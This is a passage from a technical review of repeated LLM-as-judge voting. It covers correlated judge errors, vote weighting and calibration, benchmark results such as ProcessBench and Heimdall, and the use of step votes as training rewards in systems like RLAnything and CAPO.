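When votes on the same item share an error, adding more votes doesn't remove it. Suppose the software picks one of several prompts at random and uses it for all the votes on a step. The vote share then converges to the step's rate under that prompt, which may be far from its average rate over all prompts. Take two steps with average rates of 0.8 and 0.4, a ρ of 0.2 and separately drawn prompts. The standard deviation of the gap between their vote shares can't fall below 0.28, which is large compared with the average gap of 0.4. Drawing a new prompt for every vote would remove this lower limit, and using the same prompt for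 both steps could cancel part of the shift.

### Errors that repeat across samples

The rubric study, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that majority voting made the same judge more accurate on some criteria and less accurate on others. The nine-run test described earlier used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, sampled at temperature 1. Most runs were right on 80.2% of about 170 criteria, and adding votes brought the majority's accuracy on these close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, majorities were less accurate than single calls. Compared with a single vote, the judge's overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes and 3.6 points lower with nine, a rise and fall much like the one in Liu's curve.

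The split is approximate because it comes from the same nine runs. A judge with a 55% chance of being right on a criterion would be wrong in at least five of nine runs 38% of the time, so some criteria are probably in the wrong group. But on the criteria that the judge got right less than half the time, it was right in fewer than one run in nine on average, so most of these errors were stable and did not come from near-even odds.

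Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested repeated judging on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled each case correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of the runs, so every label was known. The test set had 100 clean trajectories and 300 faulty ones. A model with 14 billion parameters judged each trajectory three times at temperature 0.7, and the final verdict was the majority vote.

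The hardest faults to detect were invented promises in the final reply, such as saying that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the case. The majority vote missed 42 of 50. In 32 of these, no sample flagged the trajectory, and in the other 10, one sample did. Flagging a trajectory whenever at least one sample flagged it would have raised detection of these faults from 16% to 36% and false alarms on clean runs from 1% to 2%. Mohammadi chose this rule after looking at the votes, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

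Three judgements per trajectory can't show whether the judge would ever flag the other 32 faults. It raised ten flags in 126 judgements, a rate of about 8%. If every missed fault had that rate, about 33 of the 42 would get no flag in three tries, close to the observed 32. Dozens of votes per trajectory could then separate most of the faulty runs from clean ones by vote share, since the judge rarely flags clean runs. But the same counts could arise if the judge never flags some of these faults and flags others more often. Extra votes would then help only with the faults it sometimes flags.

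The judge's written explanations suggest that it didn't overlook the reply. When the same model judged each trajectory once at temperature 0, it missed 41 of the invented promises. By a keyword count, 39 of its explanations discussed the reply, and 11 mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

### Different judges

Adding other judges can help if they make different errors. Suppose several judges each have the rates in the worked example, but the half of bad steps that is hard for one judge is unrelated to the half that is hard for another. If we average the vote shares of two judges, the bad step wins only when both find it hard, so the limiting accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. With three judges it is 87.5%. If all the judges find the same steps hard, it stays at 50%.

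In measured panels, the judges' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

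Some of this correlation could come from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what is hard for a language model, so the true share could be larger.

Other studies find weaker but still substantial correlation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges compared pairs of responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so retraining a judge with a new seed gives less independence than switching to another model.

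The rubric study concludes that its three strongest judges' errors are highly individual, but those errors may be about as correlated as the ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The judges' average error overlap was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding work, and they were wrong on about 7% and 13% of criteria respectively. If overlap means the shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either judge, independent judges with those error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. The measured overlaps would then correspond to correlations of a little over 0.2.

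Judges with different designs can still share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same answer, compared with 50.3% expected under independence. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these may not be errors in the usual sense. If the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, every judge would differ from them in the same way.

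Mixed panels still reduce the error from judges differing on particular items, which repeated sampling from one judge can't. On a safety benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in ratings to the choice of judge and another 16.7% to these item-specific differences. The first part is mostly general leniency or severity, which cancels when one judge ranks two items. The second doesn't cancel and shrinks only with more judges, though adding judges doesn't remove errors they all share.

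### Different prompts and inputs

Changing the prompt changes the vote rates, but not always for the better. In the rubric study, a stricter prompt raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on coding work by 8.5 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Mixing prompts therefore relies on the prompts causing different errors and on none of them doing much harm. Kohli also tried new wording, a reversed order of labels and a higher temperature, and the nine judges were still worth about 2.2 independent ones. Asking for written reasoning lowered this to 1.9. In each trial all nine judges used the same variant, so the results don't show how much one judge would gain from mixing several prompts.

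A judge may also lack the information it needs. Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter model with only the customer's request and the agent's final reply as input. Four of the six fault types, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, leave the reply unchanged, so the judge receives identical text for the faulty run and the clean one. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. More votes could not separate the faulty runs from the clean ones. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

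The instruction also mattered. When the model received every step but was instructed to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on these faults and on their clean originals fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. The model was unreliable on the invented promises under both instructions.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

When judges differ in quality, the better ones should count for more. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives each judge a weight equal to the log odds of its accuracy, log(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.20 for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time, so the first outvotes five of the second. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, which reverses its vote. Li's "Calibrated Jury Theorem" bounds the error of the weighted vote when both answers are equally likely beforehand:

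P(wrong decision) ≤ ½ × the product over all judges of 2√(p(1 − p)).

A judge with accuracy 0.3 lowers the bound as much as one with accuracy 0.7, and only a judge with accuracy of exactly 0.5 does not lower it. The theorem assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, and that each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is right.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) drops the second assumption by using separate accuracies for good items (p₊) and bad items (p₋), but it still requires errors to be independent. A "good" vote adds log(p₊/(1 − p₋)) to the score and a "bad" vote adds log((1 − p₊)/p₋). For the lenient judge with p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3, these are 0.25 and −1.10, so one "bad" vote outweighs four "good" votes.

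Weighting does little for repeated votes from one judge. The votes all have the same two weights, so if J is positive, the weighted total ranks two steps with the same total number of votes in the same order as the plain count does. Treating the repeats as separate judges also greatly overstates the evidence. Nine "good" votes from a judge that is right 80% of the time would seem to give odds of 4⁹, or 262,144 to 1, even if the step is one that this judge always gets wrong. Votes from separate models can overstate the evidence too. When Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

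Results for mixed panels vary. On one of Li's benchmarks, with 38 judges and 350 pairs of responses, log-odds weighting raised accuracy from 70.4% with a simple majority vote to 73.9%, but using only the three best judges gave 80.3%. Kohli found that neither weighting by accuracy nor a standard method that estimates error rates without labels closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Kohli's judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36% on the main dataset, so their weights were probably too similar to change much.

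Li still argues for keeping weak judges when the goal is a reliable probability rather than a single verdict. After a further calibration step, the full panel had a lower log loss (a penalty for misplaced confidence) than the five best judges on all four benchmarks. The size of the improvement is questionable. An item's log loss is at least 0.69 if the right answer gets a probability below one half, so a panel of 38 judges with the reported average of 0.016 could be wrong on at most 2.3% of items. Before calibration, the panel was wrong on 26%. Rescaling a panel's score doesn't normally remove that many errors, so the calibration may have picked up a pattern in how the pairs were labelled.

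### Calibrating by type of item

Human labels can show where a judge's rates are high or low. If the judge is harsher on long trajectories, labelled examples of each length can be used to convert a vote share into the probability that an item of that length is good. This can correct comparisons between items of different types. Within a type, the conversion leaves the order unchanged unless J is negative, in which case it reverses the order.

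Detecting such a reversal can take many labelled steps. Suppose the hard bad steps in the worked example belong to a recognisable type, in which the judge passes good steps 80% of the time and bad ones 85% of the time. With one vote per step, we would need about 310 labelled good steps and 310 labelled bad ones for a 95% chance of getting the sign of J right.

The number of labels needed grows with the number of types. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 types by length, task family and intensity of tool use, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each type. With 600 labels, the types that met this requirement covered only 21% of the trajectories to be judged; with 4,800, they covered 80%.

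Using one pair of average rates for everything takes less work but can fail badly. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues corrected the judged success rates of four agents with the judge's true average rates, and the corrected rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts.

Calibration by type assumes that the judge's rates are nearly constant within each type. In Mohammadi's test, the invented promises came in four wordings. In single runs at temperature 0, the judge caught all 8 cases of one wording, an apology with a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 cases of the other three. Someone calibrating by fault type would use the average detection rate of 18%, which describes none of the four wordings and overrates the judge on most of these faults. They would discover this only by labelling each wording separately.

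Ameur and colleagues recommend that humans check a random sample of the trajectories instead. In the simulation with 48 types, checking 12% of the trajectories kept the average error in an agent's estimated success rate at about 2 percentage points, because the method doesn't require the judge's errors to follow any pattern. But it corrects averages over many trajectories and doesn't show which of two unchecked trajectories is better.

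## What repeated judging has gained in tests

Researchers usually test repeated judging by fixing a set of solutions and sampling more judgements of each one. In mathematics, this has helped, but less than independent votes of equal accuracy would. Eight judgements per step added about 5 points to one judge's score, and 64 verdicts per solution removed more than half of another judge's errors. Most of these tests measure how often the combined label is right rather than how often good solutions rank above bad ones, so they are only indirect evidence about the ranking theorem.

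### How ProcessBench scores a judge

Many of the tests use *ProcessBench*, the expert-checked solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected. A judge reads a problem and a complete solution, then names the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. The first wrong step in the baker's calculation is step 3, so a judge that names step 2 or step 4 gets no credit, even though it was right to reject the solution.

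The set contains 2,221 solutions with an error and 1,179 without, in four groups that range from grade-school to Olympiad problems. Within each group, let a be the judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and b its accuracy on sound ones. Zheng and colleagues combine them into an F1 score, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers. A judge that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. Papers usually report the average F1 over the four groups.

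The labels are somewhat uncertain. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the answer, and they discarded about 30% of solutions. The first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions kept in the hardest group. Even an excellent judge might therefore score below 100.

### Eight judgements per step

GenPRM, the judge that Zhao and colleagues trained, writes a critique of each step, runs a short program to check it and then answers "Yes" or "No". With eight judgements, thresholding the average "Yes" probability is close to a majority vote when most of the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, list the F1 scores of two sizes of GenPRM, with 7 and 32 billion parameters:

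| Problems | 7B, one judgement | 7B, eight | 32B, one judgement | 32B, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 78.7 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| MATH (competition) | 80.3 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 86.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.2 | 78.4 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 69.8 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| Average | 75.2 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Both models gain about 2 points on the easiest group and 7 on the hardest. On average, the small model with eight judgements beats the large one with a single judgement. If their critiques are about equally long, the small model's eight judgements use roughly 1.75 times as much computation as the large model's one.

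Writing a critique at all raised the score more than repeating it did. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 7B judge on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" directly, and it scored 60.0. Adding critiques and programs raised the score by 15 points to 75.2, and seven further judgements added 5 more. The programs also helped, as the 32B model with eight judgements scored 82.6 with them and 79.3 without.

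*ScalePRM* tests labels on single steps more directly. Its authors labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. A single verification by the judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model, agreed with these labels on 76% of steps, and the majority verdict of 16 verifications agreed on 89%.

This is a large improvement, but overall agreement doesn't determine p₊ and p₋, and a lenient judge can still score well when most steps are correct. For example, 92.3% of the step labels were "correct" in the 1,000 critiques that Khalifa and colleagues used to train their judge. On that mix, a judge that accepted every step would exceed 89% agreement.

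### Votes on where the error is

FlexiVe, a judge built by Zhong and colleagues, reads the whole solution in each run and returns the position of the first error. It writes short critiques in its fast mode and long ones in its slow mode. The system starts with k fast runs and accepts their most common answer if a large enough share agree. Otherwise it adds k/8 slow runs and uses their result.

This scored 79.7 on *ProcessBench* with k = 32 and 80.8 with k = 128, so quadrupling both the number of fast runs and the number of slow runs held in reserve gained only 1.1 points. A majority vote over 64 slow runs scored much higher, at 86.3. The same table has no score for a single slow run, so it is unclear how much of this advantage comes from voting and how much from longer reasoning.

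Agreement among the fast runs is a sensible signal for when to use the slow mode, but it misses errors that the judge makes every time. If nearly all the fast runs overlook the same mistake, they agree, and the system doesn't call the slow mode.

Voting on error positions also behaves differently from voting on each step. Suppose three of eight runs find no error, while the other five report errors at steps 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The most common answer is "no error", although most runs find an error. FlexiVe reduces this problem by treating nearby positions as the same answer.

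### Several critiques or one longer critique

Khalifa and colleagues tested their judge, ThinkPRM, by using it to choose answers to 100 competition problems. Another model generated up to 32 solutions to each problem, and ThinkPRM scored each one. The system then added the scores of solutions that reached the same final answer and picked the answer with the highest total. Averaging the scores from four critiques per solution gave higher accuracy than using one critique, but eight critiques did about as well as four.

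This plateau is weak evidence about the judge. With 100 problems, one extra correct answer changes accuracy by a percentage point, so the test can't detect small gains. Scores are also added up across solutions with the same answer, so good solutions contribute to a shared total, which may hide scoring errors on individual solutions. The comparison also changes more than the number of critiques, because the single critique used the model's most likely word at each step, while the repeated ones were sampled randomly.

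Repeated judging helped more when it guided the search for a solution. When a smaller ThinkPRM chose which partial solutions to extend, using four critiques per candidate instead of one improved accuracy by more than 5 points. The votes also changed which solutions the search produced, so the gain didn't come only from better labels.

A judge can also use extra computation to write one longer critique. Khalifa and colleagues made ThinkPRM continue its critique by adding phrases such as "Let me double check" after a verdict. They compared two and four rounds of this with two and four separate critiques, at the same total length. Neither method was clearly better, though separate critiques seemed slightly better when there were eight solutions to choose from.

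In theory, separate critiques have one advantage, because a second round that includes the first verdict isn't an independent vote. But a longer critique can find an error that short ones would miss however many were run. Whether longer critiques help also depends on the judge. On 200 of the hardest *ProcessBench* problems, ThinkPRM improved as its critiques grew longer, while the same base model without tuning got worse beyond 16,000 tokens.

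*ScalePRM* compared two ways of producing training labels. One took a majority vote on each step across 16 separate verifications. In the other, a judge wrote a verification, criticised it, and merged the verification with the critique. New judges trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 65.8 for the merged labels and 63.9 for labels from a single verification. Voting used 16 calls and merging used three, so these results don't show which is better with the same number of calls.

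The wording of an untuned judge's prompt can matter almost as much as taking eight votes. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words in the instructions sometimes moved F1 by 3 to 4 points.

### Sixty-four verdicts on a whole solution

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) reports the longest measured curve of accuracy against number of verdicts. Its judge, also called Heimdall, reads a complete solution and gives one verdict on whether the final answer is right. Shi and Jin took 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and sampled 64 verdicts on each solution, then did the same for the 2025 AIME. To estimate accuracy with fewer verdicts, they repeatedly drew random subsets from this pool.

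On the 2024 problems, voting raised accuracy from 94.5% to about 97.5%. On the 2025 problems, accuracy with voting levelled off at about 96.0%. The 2025 problems are the fairer test, because Shi and Jin used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the judge to keep.

At 97.5% accuracy, the majority vote is still wrong on about 48 of the 1,920 solutions, or 2.5%. These solutions can account for at most 2.5 of the original 5.5 percentage points of error. At least 3 points came from solutions that Heimdall usually judges correctly, and voting removed almost all of those errors.

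The remaining errors tend to cluster. Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to one problem, at least a fifth of the remaining failures in either competition. The solver got that problem right 67% of the time, so it wasn't especially hard.

Shi and Jin also ranked solutions by their average verdict and measured the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so it equals ranking accuracy with random tie-breaking. They present it only as a plotted curve, and it mixes pairs from the same problem with pairs from different problems.

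They also used the verdicts to choose answers. For each 2025 problem they generated 256 solutions, took 64 verdicts on each and grouped the solutions by final answer. An answer's score was the average of its verdicts, minus a small penalty if few solutions reached it. The highest-scoring answer was right for 25 of the 30 problems, and the most common answer was right for 21. At least one of the 256 solutions was right for 28 problems, so a perfect choice would have solved three more.

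In each of those three problems, only one of the 256 solutions was correct. The penalty can't be the main reason that solution lost, because with 64 verdicts the penalty lowers a lone solution's score by only about 0.015. Heimdall must have given some wrong answer an average verdict that was nearly as high or higher. Shi and Jin note that all three problems require spatial reasoning, which the underlying model is weak at.

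Shi and Jin found that, for a fixed computation budget, adding solutions more often than verdicts gave better results, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and the judge can't select one that the solver never produced.

### How far the gains fall short of independent votes

To predict GenPRM's score with eight judgements, we would need p₊ and p₋ for a single judgement. The published F1 scores don't determine them. Suppose that every solution has eight steps, that errors occur at step 4, and that verdicts on different steps are independent. The judge then accepts a sound solution with probability p₊⁸ and finds the error in a faulty one with probability p₊³p₋. Very different judges can start from the 7B model's score of 75.2:

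| p₊ | p₋ | Sound solutions accepted | Errors located | F1, one judgement | Predicted F1, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.965 | 0.837 | 75.2% | 75.2% | 75.2 | 99.1 |
| 0.994 | 0.631 | 95.5% | 62.0% | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 0.603 | 100% | 60.3% | 75.2 | 83.4 |

The predictions assume that all good steps are equally easy to judge, that all bad steps are equally hard to judge, and that ties break at random. The judge in the last row never rejects a good step, so voting can improve only its detection of errors. Its predicted score is the lowest of any judge that fits the starting score, but GenPRM's measured score of 80.5 is even lower. The same calculation for the 32B model predicts at least 87.2, compared with a measured 82.6. The measured scores fall short of the predictions by at least about 3 points for the small model and 5 for the large one, and the gaps could be much greater.

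In the other two tests, voting also gained less than the accuracy of a single vote would suggest. If each vote had a 76% chance of matching the label on every step, the majority of 16 would match about 99% of the time, but *ScalePRM* reports 89%. If Heimdall were right 94.5% of the time on every solution, three votes would give 99.1% accuracy and 64 would give almost 100%, but the measured accuracy rose only to 97.5%.

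Errors that a judge repeats on the same items would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in the reference labels, because adding votes cannot make a judge reliably agree with a wrong label. Label mistakes could explain some of the gap on *ProcessBench* and in the 788 hand-labelled steps. They are less likely to explain the gap for Heimdall, since Shi and Jin got their labels by comparing final answers with the official ones.

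Publishing all eight verdicts on each step would allow a much better comparison than F1 does, because the verdicts would show both error rates and how much they vary from step to step.

### Stronger judges and other tasks

Within the range of accuracy covered by GenPRM and Heimdall, better judges still benefited from voting. Eight judgements closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score for the 7B GenPRM and 22% for the 32B version. Heimdall was far more accurate to begin with and still gained 3 points.

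In the rubric study described earlier, the judge's score on agents' coding work rose slightly with three votes and fell with nine, so a gain measured on mathematics is a poor guide to how voting will affect results on other tasks.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and stronger models on proofs, but did not combine their votes. A model wrote each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Lean's checks supplied the labels for the ordinary-language steps. The test set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs, and a judge succeeds on a proof only if it labels every step correctly.

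Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 72% to 80% of the proofs. All four failed on the same 26. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one shared failure at these rates. Some of the 26 failures may be due to the labels rather than the judges. For example, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count an unfinished argument as wrong at its last step. When another model reviewed a sample of flagged steps from the two most common types of mathematical error, it rated 43% as sound.

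The same models' scores on repeated runs give a rough idea of what voting could add. Each model's score had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points over three runs. The standard deviation would typically be a little over 2 points if a model had the same chance of success on every proof. The smaller spread suggests that these models succeed or fail on mostly the same proofs each time, which leaves fewer random errors for a vote to remove.

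## Using the votes as a reward in training

Developers can also use step votes to train the policy, the model that produces the steps. A single wrong ranking matters less in training, which averages over thousands of comparisons. But training also changes the trajectories the judge receives, and errors it usually misses can become more common. Wang and colleagues stated the limit theorem for one such system, *RLAnything*, which trains the policy and its judge together.

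### Rewards for the policy

The policy attempts each task several times, eight times in the experiments with agents. An attempt's outcome O is 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The judge votes m times on every step, with S = 1 for "good" and S = −1 for "bad". The step's reward is

R = O + λ × (S₁ + … + Sₘ)/m.

The constant λ sets the weight of the votes. Wang and colleagues use λ = 1 and m = 3, which gives these rewards:

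| "Good" votes | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

A step from a failed attempt can never earn more than one from a successful attempt, though the two can tie at 0.

The system then compares steps at the same position in different attempts at the same task. It calculates each step's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of these steps from the step's own reward and dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely.

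If all eight attempts fail, a pure outcome reward makes every advantage zero and the policy learns nothing. The votes can still separate better steps from worse ones, but they also add noise. If 23 of the 24 votes on the eight steps at one position are "good", the step with the single "bad" vote gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as an outcome reward would give to one failure alongside seven successes. When the eight steps are equally good, more votes don't help, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up whatever chance differences remain. But these errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel over many updates.

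### Rewards for the judge

The judge receives a reward of R × S for each vote. If a step from a successful attempt gets two "good" votes and one "bad" one, R is 1.33, so the reward is 1.33 for each "good" vote and −1.33 for the "bad" vote. The system standardises these rewards across the m votes on the step, and training makes the judge more likely to vote "good" on such steps.

Standardising keeps only the sign of R. With λ = 1, R has the same sign as the outcome whenever the votes are split, so the judge learns to predict outcomes. With λ = 4, a two-to-one majority would outweigh the outcome, and the judge would learn to agree with its own majority. When all three votes agree, they get the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from that step.

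The second theorem in *RLAnything* describes what the judge's reward favours before standardising. Let s be the probability that the policy succeeds at a task, and let c₊ and c₋ be the judge's current values of p₊ and p₋. The derivation is short if these rates are the same for every trajectory and λ = 1:

1. On a successful trajectory, R averages 1 + (2c₊ − 1) = 2c₊, and a new vote averages 2p₊ − 1.
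2. On a failed trajectory, R averages −2c₋, and a new vote averages 1 − 2p₋.
3. Multiplying each pair and weighting by s and 1 − s gives the judge's average reward:

4 × [s c₊ p₊ + (1 − s) c₋ p₋] + a constant.

Ranking depends on p₊ + p₋, which weights both rates equally, but the judge's reward weights them by s c₊ and (1 − s) c₋. For a judge with current rates of 0.8 and 0.6, these weights are 0.40 and 0.30 if the policy solves the task half the time, but 0.72 and 0.06 if it solves the task 90% of the time. At the 90% solve rate, raising p₊ to 0.9 would increase the judge's reward even if p₋ fell to zero, which would change J from 0.4 to −0.1. At the 50% solve rate, the same change would lower the reward. When the policy nearly always fails, p₋ gets more weight and the reward favours a judge that rejects everything.

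This imbalance does harm only if improving one of p₊ and p₋ worsens the other. A judge that learns to recognise an error can improve both, but one that can't tell the steps apart can only become more lenient or more severe. Standardising changes the weights but doesn't remove the problem, because on a task with 90% success, nine out of ten trajectories still push the judge towards "good".

The theorem also gives a reason to keep λ at 1 or below. For other values of λ, the weight on p₋ is proportional to 1 − λ + 2λc₋. With λ = 4 and c₋ = 0.3, this is −0.6, so training would make a lenient judge more lenient. Wang and colleagues assume that both rates are at least one half, which would rule this case out. They call the assumption mild, but many of the lenient judges described earlier don't meet it.

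### Keeping tasks at medium difficulty

*RLAnything* rewrites tasks that the policy solves more than 80% or less than 20% of the time. A language model receives a summary of the steps that received at least one "bad" vote and proposes a harder or easier version of the task. The system accepts a harder version if the policy solves it less often than the original but still more than 20% of the time. It accepts an easier version if the policy solves it more often than the original but still less than 80% of the time.

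In one example, the policy always succeeded at copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. The rewritten task also required renaming the column, and the success rate fell to 62.5%. In another, the policy always failed to build a pivot table, and adding hints raised its success rate to 12.5%, or one success in eight attempts. The judge would therefore still learn mostly from failures.

Some rewritten tasks could be impossible, which would teach the judge to reject good work. To check this, Wang and colleagues gave the accepted tasks to stronger models, which solved 94% to 97% of them at least once in 16 attempts.

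### Results with three votes

Wang and colleagues tested the system on computer use, a text-based household game and programming. They added its parts one at a time:

| Success rate (%) | Before training | Outcome and votes, fixed judge | Judge also trained | Tasks also adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, training tasks | 40.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Computer use, new kinds of task | 16.1 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
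| Text game, familiar kinds of task | 39.0 | 51.1 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| Text game, new kinds of task | 44.9 | 59.3 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| Programming (LiveBench) | 31.3 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

Every part helped, but some of the later gains were small. On the 139 computer tasks of new kinds, adjusting the training tasks added 1.3 points, or about two tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first stage, which includes an ordinary outcome reward, so the table doesn't show how much the votes contributed. The training curves are better evidence of their contribution. On both computer use and the text game, combining the votes with the outcome reward gave higher success rates than using the outcome reward alone.

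In the programming result, the judge writes unit tests, small programs that check a solution, and each test acts as a judgement, so the result doesn't test repeated votes on a step. The reward is equivalent to a version of J in which one rate measures whether the test accepts correct solutions and the other measures how many wrong solutions it catches.

The agent experiments used three votes per step throughout, so they don't show whether one vote would have done as well or ten would have done better. Wang and colleagues varied λ in the text game. With λ at 1/4, 1 and 4 in the policy's reward, success rates were 48.0%, 54.1% and 53.3%. When they varied λ only in the judge's reward, the judge's accuracy on step quality was 51.8%, 55.5% and 57.4%, and its accuracy on outcomes was 62.5%, 62.4% and 60.2%. The drop in outcome accuracy at λ = 4 fits a judge that learns from its own majority. But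 under the published algorithm, λ = 1/4 and λ = 1 should train the judge identically, since R takes the sign of the outcome in both cases, so the 3.7-point difference in step quality must come from chance or from a detail of the code.

### Judging an action by what followed

An agent's action is often hard to judge before its effect is known. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of the outcome and the average vote as the reward, but gives the judge both the action and the state that followed it, such as an error message, a test result or a changed screen.

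This can raise J, because two actions that look equally reasonable may have visibly different effects. It can't distinguish between actions that look the same and have the same immediate effect, even if one attempt later succeeds and the other fails.

Agents trained to use tools such as a code interpreter scored 0.25 with the combined reward and 0.19 with the outcome reward alone. For computer use, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31. The tool-use scores come from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and the computer-use scores come from the agent's own training tasks, so neither difference is strong evidence. Both comparisons also measure the effect of the votes as a whole, so they don't show whether including the next state helps.

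For personal assistants, *OpenClaw-RL* uses the majority vote as the reward. The judge infers from the user's next message whether the last response was satisfactory. If it consistently misreads a kind of message, there is no separate outcome reward to counteract the mistake.

### Four critiques per solution

In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of combining votes during training on mathematics. Their judge is a general-purpose model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, much larger than the policies it helps to train. It reads a reference solution and the policy's whole solution, then lists the wrong steps. They prompt it not to reject a step merely because the step builds on an earlier mistake.

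Each token in a solution earns 2 points if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In either case, it loses 1 point if it belongs to a step that the critiques flag. With four critiques, the unanimous rule flags a step only if all four object to it. The majority rule flags a step if at least half object, so two are enough, whereas a strict majority would need three.

Suppose critiques are independent given the step. For the lenient judge, with p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3, the table gives the probability that each rule flags a step and the resulting J. The last column gives J for a judge with both rates at 0.8.

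| Objections needed | Good step flagged | Bad step flagged | J, lenient judge | J, judge with 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critique only | 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Any of four | 34% | 76% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Two of four (CAPO's majority) | 5% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Three of four | 0.4% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Counting a tie as an objection makes a large difference for the lenient judge. If a penalty required unanimous objections, this judge would provide almost no signal, though nearly all of its few penalties would be deserved.

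Xie and colleagues trained four policies and averaged their scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests:

| Policy | Outcome only | One critique | Majority of four | Unanimity of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 15.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3 | 31.1 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 36.3 |

Unanimity worked best for the two smallest policies and the majority rule for the two larger ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that weak policies need the most reliable signal, while strong ones benefit from a looser rule that lets them explore different valid approaches. But the majority rule penalises more steps than unanimity does, so it isn't clear why it would encourage exploration. The pattern is also tentative, since it rests on four policies and differences of a point or two. On Qwen2.5-7B, four critiques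 with the majority rule scored just 0.2 points higher than a single critique and required about four times as much judging.

A penalty proportional to the share of objections, which is closest to *RLAnything*'s average vote, did no better than a single critique, scoring 16.7 on Llama-3-1B and 36.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. As in the ThinkPRM test, only the repeated critiques used random sampling, so the comparison varied both the sampling and the number of critiques.

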